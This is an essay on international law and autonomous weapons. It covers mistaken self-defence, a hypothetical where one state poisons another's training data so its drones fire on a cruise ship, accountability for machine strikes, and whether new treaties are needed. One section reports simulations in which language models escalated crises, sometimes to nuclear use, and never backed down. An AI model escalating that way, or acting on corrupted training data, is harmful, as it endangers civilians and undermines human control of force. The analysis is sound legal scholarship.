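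## What if a machine wrongly detects an attack?

An air-defence crew may have only minutes to find out whether an aircraft is attacking, whereas governments had days in October 1994 to find out whether Iraq would invade. On 3 July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, and its crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack. The crew fired about seven minutes after the plane took off from the Iranian airport of Bandar Abbas.

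Unlike the owner of a drone that strays across a border, the captain meant to use force, but he wrongly believed he was under attack. Software used to detect missiles, ships or aircraft can make the same mistake. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest error of this kind excuses the state.

### What states said about Flight 655

George Bush, then the American vice-president, told the Security Council that the ship had "acted in self-defence". He said that the captain's information indicated a hostile military aircraft and that seven warnings had gone unanswered. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Eight Hundred and Eighteenth Meeting* (1988) also records that Bush offered money to the victims' families, but "not as a matter of legal obligation". In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million, still without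 accepting liability.

Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, called the attack deliberate and disputed the American account of it. Officials in Washington had first said that the plane was descending and outside the commercial air corridor, but another American warship reported that it was climbing, and the Pentagon later told members of Congress that it had been inside the corridor. Velayati argued that even an accident would leave the United States responsible. He said its leaders had given their officers broad permission to fire in crowded airspace and must have known what would happen, so calling it an accident only moved the blame from the ship's crew to the leaders in Washington. The same argument would apply to a government that sets a machine's rules for firing.

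Other governments spoke the next day, according to the Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Eight Hundred and Nineteenth Meeting* (1988). China condemned the attack and said that the United States had "unshirkable responsibility". Yugoslavia, which had lost six citizens, called the attack a breach of international law. Nepal said that signs of mistaken identity had muted its outrage, but that it would still have preferred an unqualified apology and full compensation.

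Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and former White House lawyer, draws on work by the legal scholar Marko Milanovic to suggest that several states seemed to share the American view that a mistake of fact might not make a state responsible. She lists Britain, Italy, France, Argentina, Japan, West Germany and Brazil. The speeches of 15 July offer little support for this. The first six of those states expressed sorrow, and some spoke of an error or an accident, but none said that a reasonable mistake makes a use of force lawful. Britain came closest, by saying that naval forces in the Gulf were entitled to defend themselves. France declined to judge before an inquiry.

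On 18 July, Zambia's delegate thought the crew had probably made a mistake, but added that electronic malfunction and human error are both "foreseeable in air defence", according to the Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Eight Hundred and Twentieth Meeting* (1988). This second point matters more for machines. Two days later, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 616 (1988), which expressed distress and asked for a full explanation of the facts. The resolution did not decide whether the United States had broken the Charter.

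### Two rules for honest mistakes

Under strict liability, a state violates the Charter whenever it uses force against an attack that is not happening, however careful it was. Article 51 fits this reading because it allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", not if a state reasonably believes that one is occurring. CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, a guide from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, takes a similar view of state responsibility in general. It treats breach as an objective question and notes that the International Law Commission's list of circumstances that excuse a breach does not include mistake. A state that responds to a cyber operation by retaliating against the wrong country therefore acts at its own risk.

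A case from 1904 supports the same conclusion. Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. An international commission found the firing unjustifiable, though it did not find the Russian commander negligent. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) treats this as absolute liability. But the commission reported 40 years before states adopted the Charter, so its finding is weak evidence of what Article 51 requires.

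The rival rule is that a state commits no violation if its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, though a negligent or reckless state would still be responsible. Milanovic tentatively supports a limited version, for on-the-spot defensive reactions in circumstances that meet the *Caroline* formula. Under the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, the test is also whether the state's judgement was reasonable on the information it had at the time.

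The case for treating a reasonable mistake as lawful is that nobody under apparent attack can be certain, and a state that waits for certainty may wait until the missile hits. But strict liability still lets the state act without certainty, and holds it responsible if it turns out to be wrong. Strict liability also makes it clearer what the victim may do next. If A sinks one of B's frigates by mistake and is about to fire on another, B plainly needs a right to shoot back. But if A broke no rule because its mistake was reasonable, both sides could be firing lawfully at each other.

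In some cases both rules lead to the same result. In January 2020 Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed 176 people. Iran said that an operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile, and its investigators traced the error partly to a radar that the crew had not realigned after moving their launcher. Failing to realign the radar was hardly reasonable care. The two rules lead to different results only when a state has taken reasonable care and its system fails anyway.

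### Three accidents under water

Deeks examines how the law applies when a machine wrongly detects an attack. She finds little state practice on mistaken self-defence and apparently no earlier scholarship on the standard of care for AI used in self-defence, meaning how much effort a state must make to comply with the law for a mistake not to count as a violation. She tentatively concludes that the state must act in good faith and objectively reasonably. It would have to train the system on enough good data, test it in development and again in realistic conditions, make sure that it uses only necessary and proportionate force, and review it as a weapon.

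Deeks would add three further checks: a very high level of confidence in the system's performance, attempts by friendly hackers to break into it, and trials against an opposing AI system. If governments think these checks go beyond what a reasonable state would do, she wants them to adopt a stricter standard that includes the checks. She calls this standard "abundance of caution" and compares it to the way states sometimes regulate hazards before the science is settled.

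In one hypothetical case, state A keeps a fleet of armed underwater vehicles at sea indefinitely, ready to fire missiles at the source of any attack or imminent attack. A's navy has run its standard tests on them, but the system is flawed. When two warships from state B pass peacefully through A's coastal waters, as the law of the sea allows, the vehicles wrongly detect an imminent attack and sink both ships.

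Strict liability would make A responsible. A might escape responsibility under the reasonableness standard, but Deeks would apply a stricter version that requires A to prove it had been careful. She doubts that A could do this, because thorough testing should have revealed the fault. She also thinks a reasonable state would switch off the fleet after the incident and test it again. Proof may be difficult under either version of the standard, since A's engineers may never learn why the vehicles fired. A might owe compensation even if it had committed no violation.

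The vehicles' error is also hard to treat like a captain's honest mistake because a machine has no honest belief. We must instead judge whether the people who built and deployed it were honest and careful. Milanovic's exception is for defenders who have no time to deliberate, but the fleet's designers had months or years. This is a good reason to demand much more care from them than from the captain of the *Vincennes*.

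In one scenario, state B secretly corrupts the data that state A uses to train its vehicles, knowing that this may make them fire at harmless objects. The vehicles mistake a cruise ship from state C, carrying 1,000 passengers, for a warship about to attack. They fire at the ship and at a naval operations centre in C.

If B corrupted the data before A's weapons review, A is probably responsible, because a reasonable state would have protected its data and its tests would have exposed the problem. If B got past reasonable defences after the review, A could argue that it had acted as a reasonable state would. It could also plead force majeure, an excuse for events beyond a state's control that make it impossible to comply with the law. Others would reply that anyone who deploys such a system should expect hackers. Deeks considers whether B coerced A, but finds the situation closer to a hijacking.

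B's legal position depends on what it could foresee. Few lawyers would call corrupting data a use of force in itself. If B could foresee that the vehicles would launch missiles, the case is stronger that it caused an unlawful use of force against C. Otherwise, B has probably only intervened unlawfully in A's affairs. C has lost a cruise ship and may want to respond with force. If C believes A's explanation, it should conclude that force is unnecessary, so A has to contact C at once and may have to share its technical records.

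**Two systems can provoke each other.** State A's underwater vehicles meet State B's just outside A's territorial sea and approach to examine them with sonar. B's vehicles respond to sonar by jamming it. A's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. B's vehicles fire at anything that shoots in their direction, and they sink all of A's vehicles.

Each rule has some defence. The US Navy's handbook says that warning shots are not a use of force, and a vehicle may reasonably treat shots as hostile. Deeks is more critical of A for making jamming a trigger for shooting, and questions whether B's vehicles needed to defend themselves when no lives were at risk. She thinks a clash like this might have counted as force majeure in 2015, when it would have been a freak event. She concludes that both sides were unreasonable not to foresee it now that many states use such vehicles.

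The jamming and the shots were real, and neither side's vehicles misread them, so better sensors would not have prevented this clash. The fault lay in how the two sets of rules combined, and neither navy could have found it by testing its own vehicles alone. Testers might have found it in trials against an opposing system, but only if they had guessed roughly how B's vehicles would behave.

### Ten false alarms a year

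Deeks believes that her stricter checks would very likely have prevented all three accidents. That may be too optimistic for systems that watch for rare events. Consider a detector that monitors 10,000 harmless ships and aircraft a year and misjudges only 0.1% of them. It raises 10 false alarms a year. If a real attack comes once in 50 years and the detector always catches it, there are 0.02 genuine alarms a year on average. The share of alarms that are genuine is:

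0.02 / (0.02 + 10) ≈ 0.2%

Over 50 years, the detector would raise about 500 false alarms and one real one. A state that connected it directly to a missile battery would therefore fire on about 500 harmless ships or aircraft and one attacker. Although the detector would be 99.9% accurate on harmless traffic, a reasonable government that had done this calculation could not believe an alarm without other evidence.

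Checking each alarm against a second source of information greatly reduces the number of false alarms. The table assumes that the check confirms every real attack and rules out 99% of false alarms.

| Situation | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 10 a year | 0.2% |
| With one independent check | 1 in 10 years | 17% |
| With two independent checks | 1 in 1,000 years | 95% |
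| Detector alone, in a month with a 10% chance of attack | 0.8 that month | 11% |

A second check, like a second human reviewer, adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The last row shows why an alarm is more believable in a crisis, though even then it would be wrong about nine times out of ten. The crew of the *Vincennes* was in battle, but Velayati told the Council that scheduled flights used that air corridor at least 14 times a week.

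Engineers could try to make the detector more accurate. For half of its alarms to be genuine, it could mistake no more than two in a million harmless tracks for attacks. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million harmless tracks without a false alarm, or 150 years of this traffic. Simulation and old recordings could shorten the testing, but neither reliably shows what an enemy's next aircraft will look like. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm also makes the detector more likely to miss a real attack.

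A detector whose alarms are nearly always false can still be useful. An alarm can justify waking the captain, sending a drone to look or radioing the other ship, and ten alarms a year is not a heavy workload. An alarm alone cannot reasonably justify killing people. Shooting down something that is certainly unmanned is easier to justify, since the only loss from an error may be a drone.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. Petrov's reasoning was an independent check on the satellites because it relied on what an attacker would plausibly do. A program could make the same comparison, but only if somebody had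 thought to include it or the program could derive it itself.

### Language models in simulated crises

Governments may also ask AI models what to do after an alarm. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models by having each one run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. The countries could choose actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated to some degree, even in scenarios that began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

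In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in or withdrew, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, which is worrying if the reason for using a model is that time is short.

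These results do not show how often a real system would start a war. The models had only the information supplied in the game, the researchers chose which actions were available, and the models' choices had no real consequences. Different instructions might have produced different behaviour. Payne's games also had no human players for comparison, and people use nuclear weapons more readily in war games than governments have in reality. Most importantly for mistaken self-defence, neither experiment focused on false alarms. A more useful test would give a model warnings that are wrong at a known rate and measure how often it waits for confirmation.

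A government might instead use software to predict whether a limited strike would grow into a war. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, thinks such forecasts would give leaders false confidence. He points to Vietnam, where American officials trusted statistics such as body counts and badly underestimated how long their enemy would keep fighting. Software can produce an exact percentage even if it leaves out factors that are hard to measure, such as luck and the will to fight.

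### Agreements between rivals

A state can test its own systems, but states have to cooperate to prevent their machines from triggering attacks on each other. One model is the agreement on incidents at sea that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, which required their ships to keep clear of each other, banned simulated attacks and set up regular meetings to discuss complaints. In 2014 the United States, China and other Pacific states adopted a non-binding naval code with standard signals for unplanned encounters.

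Both agreements were written for crews who can read a signal and hesitate. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021), which remains a proposal. Even a modest agreement could work, because changing any one step would have interrupted the sequence of events in Deeks's third scenario. The two states could agree that their vehicles will not approach each other to use sonar, will not treat jamming as an attack, or will retreat from warning shots if nobody is on board. They would have to disclose only a few things their software will never do, not the software itself. Checking compliance would be difficult, though each clash would provide some evidence.

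Hotlines help at a later stage. Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States and China have had one between their leaders since 1998 and between their defence ministries since 2008. A call could stop the two navies from sending more underwater vehicles, but it would come too late to stop the first ones, which might finish their exchange in minutes. The other side also has to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The caller needs to be able to explain what happened, so a state should keep records that let its duty officers find out within minutes what its machines did.

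Governments have made their strongest commitments on nuclear weapons, but have not agreed a treaty. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political, with no means of verification, and Russia was not part of it. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, though the United States and Russia opposed it.

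These promises rule out a machine that launches by itself, but they do less about a machine's false warning of a missile attack. A president might have about ten minutes to decide, with officers and screens all showing the same attack. A more useful promise would cover the warning as well as the launch. The United States already looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile, and other nuclear states could commit to doing the same. They could also promise not to launch on a warning alone. That is easier for a state with missile submarines at sea, which would probably survive a first strike, so the state could wait to see whether the first warheads landed before responding.

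## Who is responsible for an unlawful strike by a machine?

International law separates the responsibility of states from the guilt of individuals. A state that breaks its obligations must make reparation, usually by paying compensation, while a person who commits a war crime can go to prison. Many writers warn of an "accountability gap" for autonomous weapons, but the gap is different for states and individuals.

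Suppose state A is at war with state B. A colonel in A's army sends an autonomous drone to search a road for rocket launchers. A sergeant activates it and watches its video. The drone, which runs software from a private company, mistakes a lorry loaded with drainpipes for a launcher and destroys it, killing the driver and four of his relatives.

### Why the strike counts as the state's act

The main rules on state responsibility are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001. Conduct that is attributed to a state counts as the state's own. Article 4 attributes to a state the conduct of all its organs, including its army. Under Article 7, this holds even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so A could not escape responsibility by showing that the sergeant had launched the drone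 against orders. If an employee of the software company had launched it, B would have to show more, for example that A had instructed or controlled that person.

Some writers think that autonomy weakens the link to the state. The legal scholar Bérénice Boutin argues that if nobody can intervene once a weapon is active, the connection between human conduct and the breach is too vague for ordinary attribution. She would instead treat the weapon as acting under the state's direction and control. Gaeta replies in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024) that attribution never depended on physical causation. A state can act only through people, and the law decides whose acts count. The sergeant was acting for A when she activated the drone, which is enough for attribution.

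Gaeta also finds Boutin's argument inconsistent. Boutin accepts the decision to deploy a weapon as a sufficient link when an operator can override it but has little real chance to. It is hard to see why the same decision would not be enough when there is no override. Both scholars nevertheless conclude that A is responsible. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) is more doubtful about attributing unpredictable behaviour to a state, but Gaeta's view fits the Commission's articles better and prevents a government from avoiding responsibility by using software that nobody can explain.

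A could still plead force majeure, but Article 23 rules this out if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation or the state had assumed the risk. A chose to use a drone whose behaviour it could not fully predict, so the plea would probably fail. Even if it succeeded, Article 27 would leave open whether A owed compensation.

### Proving a breach and finding a court

Attribution alone does not make the strike unlawful. Scholars disagree about the legal effect of honest mistakes in targeting, much as they do about mistaken self-defence. Gaeta thinks a reasonable mistake does not excuse a breach of the ban on attacking civilians, while others, including Milanovic, think the rules on targeting implicitly allow for such mistakes. B could avoid this dispute by proving that A had neglected a feasible precaution, but A would hold most of the evidence.

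That evidence includes the video, the colonel's orders, the test results and the exact version of the software. If A updates the software every week and deletes old versions, even its own engineers may be unable to reproduce the error. Victims' families may not know that AI was used. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes an investigation by Airwars and *The Independent* into the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in an American strike in Iraq in 2024. He is the first publicly known victim of an airstrike for which officials have acknowledged using AI-assisted targeting.

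International courts can sometimes decide cases without direct evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters. The Court relied on indirect evidence, partly because a state's control over its territory can prevent others from obtaining direct proof. But when Britain refused to produce some of its naval orders, citing secrecy, the Court drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal.

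B also needs a court that can hear the case, and the ICJ can hear it only if both states have consented. Iran could bring the *Oil Platforms* case because a 1955 treaty of friendship gave the Court jurisdiction, but the United States announced in 2018 that it was ending that treaty. The Geneva Conventions have no clause giving the Court jurisdiction, so Iran has no obvious way to take the Minab school strike there. Victims who sue in their own country usually face state immunity, which the ICJ upheld in 2012 for the conduct of armed forces during war. American law also bars claims for damages over the military's combat activities in wartime.

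The law on attribution is therefore largely adequate for states. It is difficult to apply in practice because A holds most of the evidence and can often prevent any court from hearing the case.

### What the accused must have known

Individuals can more easily escape responsibility under the law itself. Gaeta argues that whoever launches an attack with an autonomous weapon commits the physical act of the crime, just as they would if a conventional missile had gone astray. The harder issue is the mental element, meaning what the accused must have intended or known.

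Someone who wants a drone to kill civilians acts with intent. Someone who sees a serious risk that it will mistake civilians for a target, and uses it anyway without good reason, is reckless. Someone who should have noticed the risk but did not is negligent. International criminal law always covers intent, covers recklessness for some crimes and in some courts, and seldom covers negligence.

Under Additional Protocol I, it is a war crime to "wilfully" make civilians the object of attack. The ICRC's commentary interprets this to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same approach. The International Criminal Court (ICC) generally applies a stricter test. Article 30 of its founding treaty, the *Rome Statute*, requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a result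 if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

The word "will" is difficult to apply to a machine that usually works. If the colonel knows that one flight in 50 ends in an attack on a civilian lorry, such an attack is unlikely on any single flight, but at least one is almost certain over 200 flights. How the word applies depends largely on whether judges consider the single flight or the whole order, as with a state's intention to use force.

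### The operator, the commander and the developer

Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, examines the different ways a person can be guilty of a crime involving AI. His analysis suggests the following results for the lorry:

| What each person knew or did | If recklessness is enough | Under Article 30 |
|---|---|---|
| All three had good test results and no warning | No crime | No crime |
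| The sergeant recognised a civilian lorry and deliberately let the drone strike | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
| The colonel knew the drone had made this mistake before and sent it anyway | Probably guilty | Doubtful |
| The colonel ignored an unread report of the earlier mistake | Doubtful | Probably not guilty |
| The developer hid failed tests from the army | Possibly guilty | Doubtful |

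**The sergeant** can be guilty if she has a duty to stop the drone and deliberately does not do so. She would have to realise what was happening and have time to intervene. If she had only two seconds of video, or trusted the label "launcher" on her screen because of automation bias, she would at most be negligent.

The colonel resembles a general in one of Coco's examples. The general knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before, but is under pressure for results and uses it in a city anyway. It destroys a school. Coco thinks the general could be guilty as the main perpetrator if recklessness is enough. Some lawyers would say the general committed the crime "through another person", with the weapon as an innocent agent. Coco objects that a weapon is an instrument, not a person, so the general committed the crime directly.

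Gaeta suggests that even under a strict test, a commander might have intent if the weapon had hit the wrong targets before. This is plausible if the error recurs in the same conditions, but one earlier mistake shows only that another is possible.

**The developer** is the hardest of the three to convict. A war crime must be linked to an armed conflict, and Gaeta notes that programmers usually work in peacetime. This objection is weaker if engineers update the software during the war, using data from recent strikes. Marta Bo argues in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) that a programmer's criminal responsibility depends on whether they had control over the technology. According to Gaeta, Bo holds that this control can continue after the weapon enters service, because the programmer has partly decided how it will behave.

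Prosecutors could try to charge the developer with aiding someone else's crime. But if the developer hid the failed tests, the colonel and the sergeant probably committed no crime for the developer to aid, so the deception can protect the developer from this charge. The Rome Statute also requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, whereas under customary law knowingly assisting may be enough. National laws on fraud or manslaughter might fit this developer better.

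Collusion would make the case easier. Coco imagines an analyst who hides a system's false alarms, an engineer who disables its safeguards and a general who authorises the strike. All three are guilty if they share a plan that is virtually certain to lead to a crime and each makes an essential contribution. The case would also be clear if one of B's own agents had corrupted the drone's training data to make it attack civilian lorries and discredit A. In a similar example, Coco would treat the saboteur as the perpetrator if corrupting the data counts as an attack.

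### Can a drone be a subordinate?

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute* applies even if a military commander only "should have known" about crimes by forces under their effective control. This test is easier to prove than Article 30's, so several scholars have tried to apply it to machines. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) examined its application to autonomous cyber weapons. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, argue that judges should recognise AI systems as "digital subordinates".

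Coco points to two obstacles to applying command responsibility to drones. A drone is a tool, and controlling a tool differs from having authority over a person. The doctrine also requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, which a drone cannot do because it has no criminal intent. Commanders also have a duty to punish offenders or report them to the authorities, which makes little sense for software.

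Judges could drop these requirements for machines, but then a colonel who carelessly used a faulty drone could become a war criminal while, oddly, one who carelessly fired faulty artillery shells at the same road would not. If states want to punish careless use of weapons, they should do so for both. Command responsibility already applies if a human subordinate commits the crime. If the sergeant had repeatedly let the drone attack civilian vehicles and the colonel should have known, he could be liable for failing to stop her.

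### How wide is the gap?

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that fully autonomous weapons would leave victims without justice because everyone involved could escape liability. Operators and commanders would often lack the intent or knowledge that liability requires, and command responsibility is hard to apply to machines. Military manufacturers are often immune from civil claims, and product liability law has other loopholes. Human Rights Watch considers personal accountability important because it deters future crimes and gives victims recognition that somebody wronged them.

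Heller replies that human soldiers also make mistakes for which nobody is criminally responsible. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a response to his work, describes this comparison as the basis of his objection. The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 supports his point. An aircraft's crew mistook the hospital for a building the Taliban had seized, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. It found that some had violated the law of armed conflict, but said this was not a war crime because they had not meant to attack a hospital.

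Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, agrees that no one "can--or should--be held criminally liable" if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. If A's officers had tested the drone properly and had no reason to expect the error, imprisoning one of them would be unjust. But a commander who recklessly uses an autonomous weapon in a city can already face prosecution where the law covers recklessness, which is a good answer to the claim that autonomy by itself creates impunity.

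The reply is less convincing for the ICC, where a reckless commander may escape conviction. The ICC also normally has jurisdiction only if the crime took place in a member state or the accused is a citizen of one. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member, so the court cannot try anyone for the Minab strike unless Iran accepts its jurisdiction or the Security Council refers the case. National courts can try a wider range of cases, but governments rarely try their own commanders for mistakes in combat.

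Another problem is that drones running the same software share its flaws, so they can repeat the same error. Deaths after the strike on the first lorry are less like unavoidable accidents, but whether they are crimes depends on what somebody learned from that strike.

### When commanders have a reason not to ask

In a 2026 article in *International Law Studies*, Kwik argues that commanders can remain ignorant of a weapon's risks even after it has killed civilians. He models how a user's state of mind changes after news of an incident, depending on whether the user investigates. AI makes it easier to stay ignorant because it can fail in unintuitive ways. A soldier quickly notices if a rifle always pulls to the left, but when a drone attacks a lorry full of pipes, the cause might be the pipes, the low sun or a single faulty camera.

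Suppose there is a 20% chance that the pipes confuse the software. In that case, one future flight in five will hit a civilian lorry. Otherwise, only one in 1,000 will. Before any inquiry, the risk per flight is:

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001 ≈ 4%

An inquiry would show the colonel that the risk is either 20% or 0.1%. If it is 20%, he has to ground a useful weapon or knowingly take a risk that could send him to prison. If he never holds an inquiry, he can keep using the weapon and later say that he thought the first strike was a fluke. Kwik calls this a perverse incentive, because commanders can reduce their criminal exposure by neglecting their duties to monitor weapons and investigate attacks afterwards.

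The colonel's defence is not perfect, because some legal systems treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowing it, and after one fatal strike he at least knows that another is possible. But a prosecutor would struggle to prove that he suspected a systematic fault and did not honestly believe the strike was a fluke. His failure to investigate may also put A in breach of its duty to take precautions, but that breach alone is usually not a war crime.

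An army can remove much of this incentive by having a separate team, rather than the colonel, investigate every reported civilian death. The team could also warn every unit using the same software and suspend its use until the cause is clear. Officers who had received the warning could no longer plead ignorance. Another of Kwik's proposals, summarised in the Asser Institute's *‘Iterative assessment’* (2025), is for armed forces to learn from each deployment of an AI system to reduce civilian harm in the next, which would save lives even if nobody faced trial.

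*Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War* (Cho, 2026) proposes that courts apply a presumption that shifts the burden of evidence to superiors when AI-supported strikes lead to possible war crimes. Superiors would then benefit less from the software's opacity. But Article 67 of the Rome Statute protects defendants from any reversal of the burden of proof, so the ICC might have to reject this approach unless states amended the treaty.

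### Should states pay without proof of fault?

Crootof argues that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations of IHL that no human intended or recklessly caused. She proposes a category of "war torts", for which a state would be liable for the harm without proof of fault. She compares this to the way industrial accidents led to modern tort law. Under her proposal, the driver's surviving relatives would not have to show why the software failed or what the colonel knew.

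This proposal is fairer than strict criminal liability for individuals, which some scholars have suggested for especially dangerous AI attacks, because a state can pay for an accident without anyone going to prison for something they could not have prevented. How much it would change the law depends on the dispute about honest mistakes. If Gaeta is right, A is already responsible for attacking the family, and the proposal mainly gives them a clearer way to claim compensation. If reasonable mistakes are lawful, it creates a right to compensation that the family would otherwise lack.

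States have accepted strict liability for another dangerous technology. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object causes on the ground, regardless of fault. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada relied partly on this treaty to claim about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. But the two countries were not at war, and states have not adopted a similar rule for autonomous weapons.

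Crootof's proposal would also give governments a financial reason to make weapons safer, but the strength of that incentive would depend on how much they had to pay for each death. Suppose A could prevent some wrongful deaths by spending $30 million on tests. After Kunduz, the United States offered about $6,000 for each person killed. At that rate, the tests would have to prevent 5,000 deaths to pay for themselves. The settlement over Flight 655 came to about $250,000 per Iranian victim, and at that rate the tests would have to prevent 120 deaths.

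Human Rights Watch also considered a no-fault compensation system but did not think it would close the accountability gap, because compensating for harm differs from assigning blame for it. That difference is a good reason to keep criminal liability for reckless commanders, but not to deny families compensation when nobody was reckless. A more serious weakness is that the no-fault rule would apply only to autonomous weapons, so an army could avoid it by adding an operator who approves each target after a brief glance. States could prevent this by extending the rule to strikes based on AI recommendations.

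Even if states were liable without fault, claimants would have to prove whose weapon it was and that the strike seriously violated IHL. A government that had to pay for every such strike would have more reason to deny that the weapon was its own. States would also need to create a body to decide claims. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the Security Council set up a commission that paid out about $52 billion, mainly from Iraq's oil revenue. This was possible because Iraq had lost the war and the Council controlled much of that revenue. For conflicts that end differently, states would have to agree to pay before they knew who would owe the money.

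## Could existing law be adapted without a new treaty?

A claims commission would need a new agreement between states. For most other problems with AI weapons, Russia, Turkey and the United States prefer to work with existing law. All three explained their positions in Geneva in September 2026, two months before states declined to start negotiating a treaty.

### The case for the law as it stands

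At a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that IHL fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for extra bans or limits. It considers human control important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey insisted that the words "control and human judgment" in the expert group's text set no standard beyond existing IHL, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. The United States was less categorical, asking for several more years of expert work on how the existing rules apply and for voluntary exchanges between states about their practice.

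These governments can point out that the law is general on purpose. In 1996 the ICJ said that IHL covers all weapons, including "those of the future". Additional Protocol I does not mention armed drones, yet hardly anyone thinks they are exempt from it. The law already forbids commanders to use a weapon if they cannot foresee what it will hit. Existing customary law also binds states that would never join a new treaty, and their weapons may matter most.

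A ban could also lead to more deaths if it covered weapons that spare civilians. Russia argues that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce harm, and President Trump made a similar claim about military AI in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Suppose that a rocket launcher stands near some houses and an artillery battery needs 30 shells to destroy it. If each shell has a 1% chance of hitting a house, the attack would cause an average of 0.3 hits on houses. An autonomous drone that needs only one warhead, and hits a house in 2% of attacks, would cause an average of 0.02. A ban on the drone would leave the commander with the shells. However, the drone's advantage depends on tests confirming the 2% figure, and it would disappear if cheap drones led the commander to attack 15 times as often.

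Early bans may also rest on wrong guesses about technology. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, states banned dropping explosives from balloons, which nobody could aim properly. William Crozier, an American delegate, had the ban limited to five years because later aircraft might strike precisely enough to shorten battles and save lives. Several great powers declined to renew it in 1907. Crozier was right that aircraft would become much more accurate, but bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the Second World War before they did. This history is a good reason not to ban a young technology permanently, and an equally good reason not to permit one just because it may become precise later.

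The weakest step in the case for relying on existing law is the inference that the law is enough because it applies. IHL does not specify how much doubt should stop an attack or how reliable a weapon must be. Russia would leave much of this to individual states. Austria warned at the same meeting that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. Australia's coalition partners already have three different policy formulas on human judgement, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. If an American program proposes a target and an Australian officer approves it, the two countries may disagree about how thoroughly the officer was required to check it.

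### Resolutions, manuals and declarations

States and scholars have tried to narrow these differences without a treaty. The General Assembly voted 159 to 2 to adopt resolution 79/239, a non-binding resolution on military AI proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. It also affirms that international law applies to "matters governed by it", a cautious wording that leaves those matters unspecified. Russia and North Korea voted against. Russia probably objected to the forum rather than to the idea that existing law applies, since it maintains that discussing autonomous weapons outside the CCW is counterproductive.

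A government can go further and publish its own detailed reading of the law, as many have done for cyber operations. That reading does not bind other states, but lawyers can use it as evidence of customary law. If all the parties to a treaty come to share a reading, their agreement can also settle what the treaty means. The American proposal for voluntary exchanges could encourage more governments to publish their readings. India also wanted a forum where states could compare how they apply the agreed principles at home.

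States can also use statements to stop the law from developing. Turkey stated for the record that "must" in the expert group's text refers only to obligations that each state already has. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it added that accepting the text did not mean accepting these duties as customary law. On Turkey's account, it therefore agreed to review its autonomous weapons only if its existing obligations already require it to.

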